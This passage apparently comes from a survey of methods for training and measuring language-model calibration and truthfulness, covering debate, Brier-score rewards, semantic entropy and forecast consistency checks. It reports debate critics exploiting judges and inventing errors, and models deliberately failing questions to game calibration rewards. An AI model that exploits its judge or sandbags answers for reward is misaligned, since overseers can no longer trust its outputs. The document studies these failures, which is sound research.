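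Bob's honesty is not a goal in this design. Only Alice's first answer matters after training, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie if this pushes Alice towards solutions that can withstand any attack. They compare him to a lawyer who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both debaters would learn to tell the truth. In this design, Bob stopped confirming correct solutions even when the prompt told him to, because conceding lowered his reward.

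Wells and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments in which exploitation of the judge worsened during training. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The accuracy of the proposed solutions nevertheless rose. This is possible because training depends on which solutions score higher than others. A judge that accepts 10% of correct solutions and 1% of incorrect ones wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but it still rewards a correct solution ten times as often as an incorrect one.

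Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the difficulty of the task. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of the problems and judge solutions well, so they had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic has more incentive to invent errors when there are few real ones to find. The word limit is at least as plausible an explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw much the same exploitation before they introduced the limit. The judges also differed, and Wells and colleagues found that a stronger judge made exploitation slower and milder but did not prevent it. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

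A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues tests the original bet more directly. They trained Bob on Alice's solutions with the correct answers available. When his reward depended on classifying the solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When it depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, so being able to recognize the truth did not make him good at persuading this judge of it. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change.

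## Training confidence against known answers

A language model can learn to state how likely its answers are to be right if training compares those estimates with ground-truth labels. Because it needs labels, this method is not unsupervised. It is included for comparison because its score depends on a record of the facts, as the correspondence theory would require, and because the experiments show what it takes to apply such a standard.

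### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out correct. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

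The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average of (*q* − *z*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *z* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If a statement has probability *p* of being true, someone who says *q* can expect a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what she says, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. She therefore does best by stating the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between *q* and *z* is not a proper scoring rule, because she can score better by exaggerating. With *p* at 0.6, saying 0.6 gives an expected difference of 0.48, while saying 1 gives 0.4.

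The Brier score also splits into three parts. Put all statements with the same stated probability into one group. For group *k*, let *w*ₖ be its share of all the statements, *q*ₖ the stated probability and *o*ₖ the share that are true, and let *o* be the share of true statements overall. Then

Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The first part, reliability, measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups differ in their share of true statements. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the statements.

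Suppose 60 of 100 statements are true. A forecaster can sort the statements into two groups of 50, with 45 true statements in group A and 15 in group B.

| Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every statement | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for A, 0.3 for B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 1 for A, 0 for B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
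| 0.1 for A, 0.7 for B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

The forecasters in the first two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but the first doesn't help tell true statements from false ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a model that always states its average success rate. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 in the first row and 0.81 in the second.

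The last row is the inverse of the second. CCS would give both the same loss, but with labels the last row scores 0.55 and the second scores 0.15.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the resulting models to students who guess on hard exam questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0, so admitting ignorance never gets a higher average reward than guessing.

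The later version of that work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), traces the errors to pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain, but grading answers only as right or wrong discourages this. Of ten influential benchmarks the paper reviewed, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even that one may give a higher score to an answer with factual errors.

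Two OpenAI models show how this can distort a comparison. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, they answered as follows.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also makes nearly four times as many errors. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. When the questions included a statement that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy was 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from guessing less often.

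Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* is above zero, so *p* must exceed *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. They tried this on four leading models from different companies. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. A model can follow this rule only if it has a good estimate of *p*.

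### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

To teach a model to make that estimate, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses how sure it is and states a confidence *q*. With *z* now equal to 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if not, the reward is

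*z* − (*q* − *z*)²

At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The best report is *q* = *p*, which yields *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right yields 0.49, compared with 0.04 for one with a 20% chance.

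The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer given with a calibrated confidence of 70% would have an expected reward of −0.21, while a nonsensical answer given with zero confidence would receive the maximum reward of 0. A model that always gave nonsensical answers with zero confidence would also have no calibration error.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have reason to be unsure.

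| Reward | Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Right or wrong | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | Six other datasets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the other datasets, the model's calibration error was 0.40 before this training. The ordinary reward increased it, and RLCR roughly halved it. The reward mattered more than the instruction to discuss uncertainty. On HotpotQA, a model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.34 even when the prompt asked for such a discussion, while an RLCR model that skipped the discussion had an error of 0.09.

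Splitting the Brier score makes the HotpotQA result look less impressive. The score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% confidence would score 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235. The model could therefore have achieved most of the improvement by always stating its average accuracy, and only 0.02 to 0.03 came from telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

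That small ability still helped when Damani and colleagues weighted each sampled answer by its stated confidence, which made the vote more accurate than a plain majority vote. Althoubi found no benefit from weighting votes by confidence, perhaps because the models he tested had not been trained on labelled answers to state their confidence accurately.

The proof that calibration does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) retested RLCR on mathematics. RLCR reduced calibration error in all three models, but accuracy was lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, by 0.6 and 2.0 points for two Qwen models and 7.4 points for a version of Llama-8B.

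Their own method also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning. After a right answer, it penalizes a gap between this confidence and the model's confidence in the answer. After a wrong one, it penalizes high confidence in the reasoning. This recovered more than half of Llama's lost accuracy and improved calibration further. But with the added penalties, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both penalties have weight λ, a model whose answer has probability *p* of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of *p*/(1 + λ*p*(1 − *p*)) in the answer, which is below *p*. With λ at 1 and *p* at 0.6, it is 0.48. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from lowering the confidence that overconfident models state, rather than from better judgment.

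### Rewards that make failure pay

Small changes to the RLCR reward can give a model a reason to make deliberate mistakes. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, for which the reward is 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, instead of doubling it, raises the threshold to about 0.65.

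Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit this. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on HotpotQA with some sources removed, at three difficulty levels, and on the easy problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
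| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and over half on hard ones, as one would expect if it chose which questions to fail. Some models gave answers like "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, the model gave up on problems that it could have learned to solve more than half the time, so such answers are not necessarily honest abstention. But models don't always exploit the double penalty, which barely reduced accuracy on another mathematics dataset and on HotpotQA questions that kept all the relevant sources.

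A reward is safe in theory if it meets three conditions. Higher confidence must raise the reward for right answers and lower it for wrong ones, reporting the true probability *p* must maximize the expected reward, and the expected reward for an honest report must rise with *p*. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee good results. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic penalties meets all three but reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems.

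Tan and colleagues also show that every safe reward is a mixture of the exams that Kalai and colleagues propose, apart from constants added to the rewards for right and wrong answers. Imagine that a model states a confidence *c* and a program uses it to sit many exams with different thresholds *t*, answering whenever *t* is below *c*. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If each exam has weight 2(1 − *t*), the total for a right answer is

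∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 1 − (1 − *c*)²

and the total for a wrong answer is −∫₀ᶜ 2*t* d*t* = −*c*². These are exactly the RLCR rewards. A model trained with RLCR is in effect preparing for all possible penalties at once.

RLCR gives a model little reason to attempt hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward only 0.01 higher than a deliberate error. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, call this a "safe failure" loophole and close it by giving every right answer at least one point more than any wrong answer. If right and wrong answers have the same calibration weight β, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* + β*p*², which rises noticeably with *p* even when *p* is small.

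### Confidence that barely varies

A model can also earn a calibration reward much as the forecaster who always says 0.6 does. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model shifted its answers among a few frequently used confidence values without learning which answers were wrong. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

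The cause seems to be the model's tendency, before training, to state high confidence. In three models, fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses a model samples, and Wang and colleagues prove that its effect on each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model samples that value. If the model states 0.95 in 99 of 100 responses, training has almost no chance to reinforce 0.3, even when 0.3 would have received a higher reward.

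They address this by fine-tuning the model beforehand. For each question, they sample 50 answers and give each a confidence target halfway between the share of right answers and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average across all 50 is still 0.6. They then balance the examples so that every confidence value appears equally often. This improved calibration and AUROC with five reinforcement learning methods. The failure does not always occur. When Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on different data, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.76.

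Commercial models vary widely in the same respect. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, including some that only a person who was at a certain place on a certain day could answer. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

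The two scores are nearly equal, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini was more accurate. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so reporting 82.7% confidence on every question would have scored about 0.143. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, and a constant report of 70.5% would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's stated confidence improved on the constant report by about 0.10, compared with 0.04 for Gemini. With only one volunteer the evidence is limited, but it suggests that Gemini's score came more from answering correctly than from recognizing its errors.

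### Agents that use tools

The problem is harder for agents, models that take many steps and use tools such as web search. Xuan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools, using only questions it got wrong in every condition. On HotpotQA, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.86 without tools to 0.97 in a version trained to search. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, it fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.87 in a version trained to run code.

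They suggest that search results are noisy but look like evidence, while a program that fails gives clear feedback. The experiment used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the kind of question may partly explain the difference. An average confidence of 0.87 in wrong answers is still very high. Training search agents with calibration rewards reduced calibration error by up to 68%.

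When a model states its confidence also matters. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models research difficult questions online and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step distinguished success from failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through the AUROC was at most 0.60. Agents often switch from one line of search to another, so their early confidence may be about one they later abandon. Even final confidence may be useful only for ranking, since *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their actual success rate.

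None of the agents in those last two studies had learned to predict the outcome of a whole task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a model to do this in simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. At each step, the model gives the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, and the final outcome labels every step. No annotator is needed because the simulation records whether the agent reached its goal.

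On recorded attempts, training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. However, a simple predictor using only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86 and beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments, so the model may have partly learned that long attempts tend to fail. In live household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mostly learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

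### Forecasts that events settle

Forecasting applies the same idea outside a simulation. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a river will pass its flood level by Friday. Nobody can label the forecast when the model makes it, but on Friday the river gauge will show whether the river passed that level. Until then, one can only check whether the model's forecasts are consistent with one another.

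The Brier score works the same way for forecasts as for mathematics, although the probability may mean something different. Damani and colleagues point out that a model's answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, and *p* expresses only what a reasoner with limited information and computing power can tell. The river's level, by contrast, may be uncertain even to someone who knows everything knowable today. A single outcome can't show that 70% was the right figure in either case, so training needs many questions.

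Outcome labels also restrict which questions are usable. The event has to fall after the period covered by the model's training text, or the model may remember the result instead of predicting it. Questions about the next decade cannot be labeled this year. Using recent events avoids a long wait, but the prompt must not reveal what happened.

### Comparing answers with labels

RLCR assumes the correspondence theory, as defined earlier, if its labels are correct. But the training program only compares one string of text with another, without checking either against the facts.

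In the 1930s, the logical positivists Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel based an objection to the correspondence theory on a similar observation. They argued that we can compare our beliefs only with other beliefs, because we cannot step outside them to compare them with reality. On this view, a label is another belief, and training a model to match it only makes the model agree with whoever wrote the label.

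Many labels fit that description. In the Alpaca task that Wen and colleagues used to test ICM, the correct answer is the one that most of a four-person panel preferred. A model trained on such labels would be calibrated if, for example, the panel agreed with 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence. Its objective would assume a consensus theory, with the panel in place of the model's own samples. The labels in HotpotQA concern facts, but Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded text, so strictly speaking their model learned the probability of a match. Li and colleagues used another language model to compare answers with the key, and Kalai and colleagues warn that such judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

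As in TTRL, wrong labels do the most harm when they follow a pattern. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the model scores best by giving 0.95 confidence to answers it can reliably identify as true, which does little harm. If the wrong labels all repeat a popular misconception, the model scores best by giving that misconception with full confidence, and its calibration would look perfect when measured against the same labels.

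The usual reply to Neurath and Hempel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coherence also gives, is that their conclusion does not follow, because truth may consist in matching the facts even if we can check beliefs only against other beliefs. The practice of correcting answer keys supports this reply. An examiner who finds that a key has Charles I dying in 1648 changes it and concludes that the old entry was wrong all along. A coherentist can reply that she found the mistake by comparing the key with other records, but the king would have died in 1649 even if every record had agreed on 1648.

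The reply defends correspondence as an account of what truth is, but engineers still have to choose labels. A useful test of a label is whether it would have changed if the facts had been different. A panel's vote on whether a medicine works may fail this test, because people who share a misconception will vote the same way whether or not the medicine works.

Proofs provide better labels, but only within a narrow area. A program such as Lean checks every step, so an invalid proof fails however many people find it convincing. But the program checks only a formal statement, and somebody has to judge whether that statement expresses the original question. A coherentist could also argue that these labels fit a coherence theory of truth, since a proof shows that a statement follows from specified axioms.

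Testing code by running it gives a label that depends on what the computer does. A sorting program that drops repeated numbers will fail on a list with two sevens, whatever its author believes. But it will pass if none of the tests contains a repeated number, so the label only records how the program did on tests that people or models chose.

Labels taken from later events are the hardest for shared opinion to corrupt, because whether a river rises doesn't depend on what forecasters agreed on. People still write the rules for settling each question, and they may have to decide what counts if the river gauge breaks. These labels are also slow to arrive for some of the questions people most need help with. If a model predicts that a new material will keep a bridge safe for fifty years, nobody can confirm it until long after the training run and the decision to build.

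## Estimating confidence without known answers

Calibration and the Brier score compare stated probabilities with recorded answers. Without recorded answers, one can still compare a model's outputs with one another. Semantic entropy compares many answers to the same question and treats agreement as confidence. Consistency checks compare the probabilities a model gives to related claims, such as "the river will flood" and "the river will not flood."

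### Entropy over meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to detect what they call confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw could easily have produced a different one. Asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of the protein and sometimes a wrong one. The method has three steps:

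1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is a group's share of the samples.

The main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simply counting the answers worked about as well. Here is the calculation for four sets of answers to a question about Australia's capital.

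| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Canberra ten times, in different words | 0 bits |
| Canberra six times, Sydney three times, Melbourne once | 1.30 bits |
| Ten different cities | 3.32 bits |
| Sydney ten times | 0 bits |

The figure in the second row is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "Canberra" would score 3.32 bits, the same as ten different cities.

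Disagreement among answers can show that some are wrong, even without labels. Only one city can be the capital, so at least four of the ten answers in the second row are wrong. But agreement doesn't show whether the answers are right, since ten answers of Sydney get the same score as ten of Canberra. Semantic entropy uses agreement among one model's samples in place of a record of the facts, so it assumes the same crude consensus theory as self-consistency voting.

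Semantic entropy nevertheless predicted errors well. Farquhar and colleagues tested it with six models on five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, biology and simple mathematics, and its average AUROC was 0.79. Entropy without grouping scored 0.69, as did a probe trained on labelled answers, which got worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, with labelled examples in the prompt, scored 0.70, although this method seemed to improve with model size.

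The method can group answers incorrectly. In one case, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one sample and to 1 October 1998 in two others. The method treated these as two different answers and wrongly reported a confabulation.

The method also has a more basic limit, which the paper acknowledges. It does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors must be a large share of all errors, because a probe trained on labelled answers can learn to spot other kinds and still did worse than their method. That inference is not very secure, since the probe learned from only 400 questions per dataset. The share may also have changed since then. Althoubi found that wrong answers match more often when a model reasons first, which suggests that semantic entropy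 would miss more of the errors that reasoning models still make.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation needed to measure semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates it from a model's activations, which avoids the repeated sampling. With Llama-2-7B, these probes detected errors better than probes trained to predict accuracy, but not as well as methods that use ten times as much computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to make the estimate with less computation. Both methods still estimate the spread of a model's answers, so they would not distinguish a misconception that appears in every sample from knowledge.

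### When agreement matches accuracy

An AUROC of 0.79 shows that agreement ranks answers fairly well, but not that it is calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by drawing 50 samples per question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

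This is surprising, because pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next word. The explanation starts from the penalty used in pretraining, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favourite answer to questions where the text gives that answer only 60% of the time. Leaving aside differences of wording, its average penalty is

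−0.6 log₂ 0.7 − 0.4 log₂ 0.3 = 1.004 bits.

Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.971 bits, and training should find such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains. They conjecture that pretraining finds these improvements, and partial proofs and the experiments support this.

To make the correction, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first word, so it must be able to predict the distribution of its answers before writing any of them. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France but not for one that requires a long calculation. As this account predicts, pretrained models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even when it was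 only slightly more common than the next.

Further training can also make calibration worse. A version of Mistral-7B trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses was clearly miscalibrated, while a version fine-tuned on example answers stayed closer to the original. Most models in use now have been trained to do more than imitate examples, and many reason before answering, so treating their agreement as a probability would be risky.

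Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which answers a model would give. Models whose answers were easy to predict this way tended to be well calibrated. The test does not use the correct answers, so it could help an engineer who has no labels.

But the explanation depends on a kind of label, the text that followed each question in the training data. Pretraining calibrates a model to what people write, so the paper expects exceptions on TruthfulQA, where the correct answers do not follow the distribution the model learned.

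### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much agreement on wrong answers to expect if a model is simply biased towards a particular wrong answer to each question. They used Ding's published samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, which came in runs of 50 per question, and selected runs in which the most common answer was wrong. They estimated how often the model was right, and which wrong answers it was biased towards, from the other runs on the same question. Then they simulated independent answers using these estimates and compared their agreement with that of the real samples. For example, if the simulated samples agree 60% of the time and the real ones 75%, the biases account for 80% of the agreement.

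They also collected new samples from five models with downloadable weights, using the same prompt and settings throughout.

| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Three gpt-4.1 models | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| Five models with downloadable weights | 100–101% | 101–106% |

The figures above 100% come from noise in the estimated preferences. The second row is close to what the procedure guarantees, because when a program draws each sample separately from the same probabilities, only the preferences can explain agreement. The gap for gpt-4.1 is harder to interpret. The people who drew Ding's samples wrote their own prompts, and when Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary from run to run, the simulation more than accounted for the agreement on AIME. They warn that they cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of how the samples were collected with their data.

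Unanimity on a wrong answer therefore needs no cause beyond a strong preference for that answer.

In the gpt-4.1 data, agreement had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85 as a confidence score. Even where agreement was high, accuracy ranged from 42% to 83% depending on the model and benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also cite *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), which found that errors a model repeats across samples are no rarer in larger models, and that four families of detection methods all have difficulty detecting them.

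### Pricing inconsistent forecasts

Related questions may expose a mistake that a model repeats in every sample. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten rules that follow from the axioms of probability. These are four of them:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
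| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a river will flood by Friday and 0.5 that it will not. If the model had to trade at those prices, a trader could charge it 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the river floods and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, making 10 cents whether or not the river floods.

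At fixed prices he could repeat the trade without limit, which would make every inconsistency infinitely bad. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which prices move as he trades. Moving a price from *p* to *p*′ earns him ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not. His best plan is to move the two prices to 0.5505 and 0.4495, which add up to 1:

- If the river floods, he earns ln(0.5505/0.6) + ln(0.5505/0.5) = 0.010.
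- If it does not, he earns ln(0.4495/0.4) + ln(0.4495/0.5) = 0.010.

In general, with *p* for the event and *q* for its negation, the sure profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

which is zero only when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check, so this pair only just fails. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of 0.057, because the measure is stricter near certainty.

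The failed check proves that at least one forecast is off by 0.05 or more, but it does not show which one. Whatever the right probability of a flood is, the two errors must add up to 0.1.

Passing the checks gives no such guarantee. A forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Someone who is almost certain of one detailed but false future, and derives all her probabilities from it, passes all ten. Her forecasts are like a set of beliefs that all fit the false story that Bishop Stubbs was hanged. The checks therefore substitute coherence for correspondence, as CCS does, but they require a stronger form of coherence because they relate each forecast to many others, not only to its negation.

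### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Real forecasters might still be inconsistent and inaccurate for the same reasons. Paleka and colleagues tested this by giving 2024 language models questions whose outcomes were already known, taken from forecasting sites or written from news articles. The table shows how strongly a forecaster's inconsistency, measured by the trader's profit, correlated with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

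| Checks used | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The conditional check predicted forecasting accuracy well on both sets of questions, while the negation check correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction on the news questions. A model's error rate on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, and consistency across all ten checks correlated slightly more strongly. The analysis included few forecasters and left out any that did worse than always saying 50%. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

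Researchers can measure a forecaster's consistency without waiting for the outcome. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which researchers can use to compare forecasters now.

### Making forecasts consistent

The trader's final prices are a consistent pair of forecasts, so they can replace the original pair. The new pair beats the old one on a logarithmic score by the amount of his sure profit, whatever happens, so it seems that the adjustment can only help.

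Paleka and colleagues tried it on forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for the news questions, repeating the adjustment four times.

| Adjusted to satisfy | Failures of that check, before and after | Average profit over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43%, 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27%, 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27%, 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

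Adjusting for negation made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent in other ways. For example, failures of the rule for "A and B" rose from 20% to 65%.

The mathematical guarantee applies only to the pair's total score. If 0.6 was the right probability of a flood, moving it to 0.55 makes that forecast worse, and the total improves because the forecast for the negated question gets better. The Brier scores presumably cover only the original questions, so the adjustment would reduce the accuracy of a model that handles negated questions badly.

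The other two adjustments brought small gains, which Paleka and colleagues do not regard as reliable. The paraphrase adjustment averages the forecasts for several wordings of a question, which may have helped simply by reducing random variation. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained to pass such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

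## How the methods compare and what they really assume

The table shows what each method measures and where that measurement can go wrong. Semantic entropy and consistency checks both estimate confidence without labels, but they have separate rows because they rely on different proxies.

| Method | Proxy for truth | A falsehood with a perfect score | When the proxy tracks the facts | Outside information |
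|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Opposite probabilities for opposite answers | Every answer reversed | Truth is the most salient difference within contrast pairs | Balanced questions, and which end of the scale means "true" |
| ICM | Labels that predict one another and break few rules | Bishop Stubbs was hanged and the newspapers hid it | The true labels form the pattern the model predicts best | Rules about which answers conflict |
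| Self-consistency voting | Frequency among samples | Sydney as Australia's capital, in every sample | The population majority is right | None |
| TTRL | Match with the model's own majority answer | 0 as the answer to every question | Majorities are often right, and errors on different questions have little in common | None in the basic version |
| Debate | The judge's verdict | A false claim whose flaw the opponent cannot find | The opponent finds the flaw and the judge recognizes it | The judge's own knowledge |
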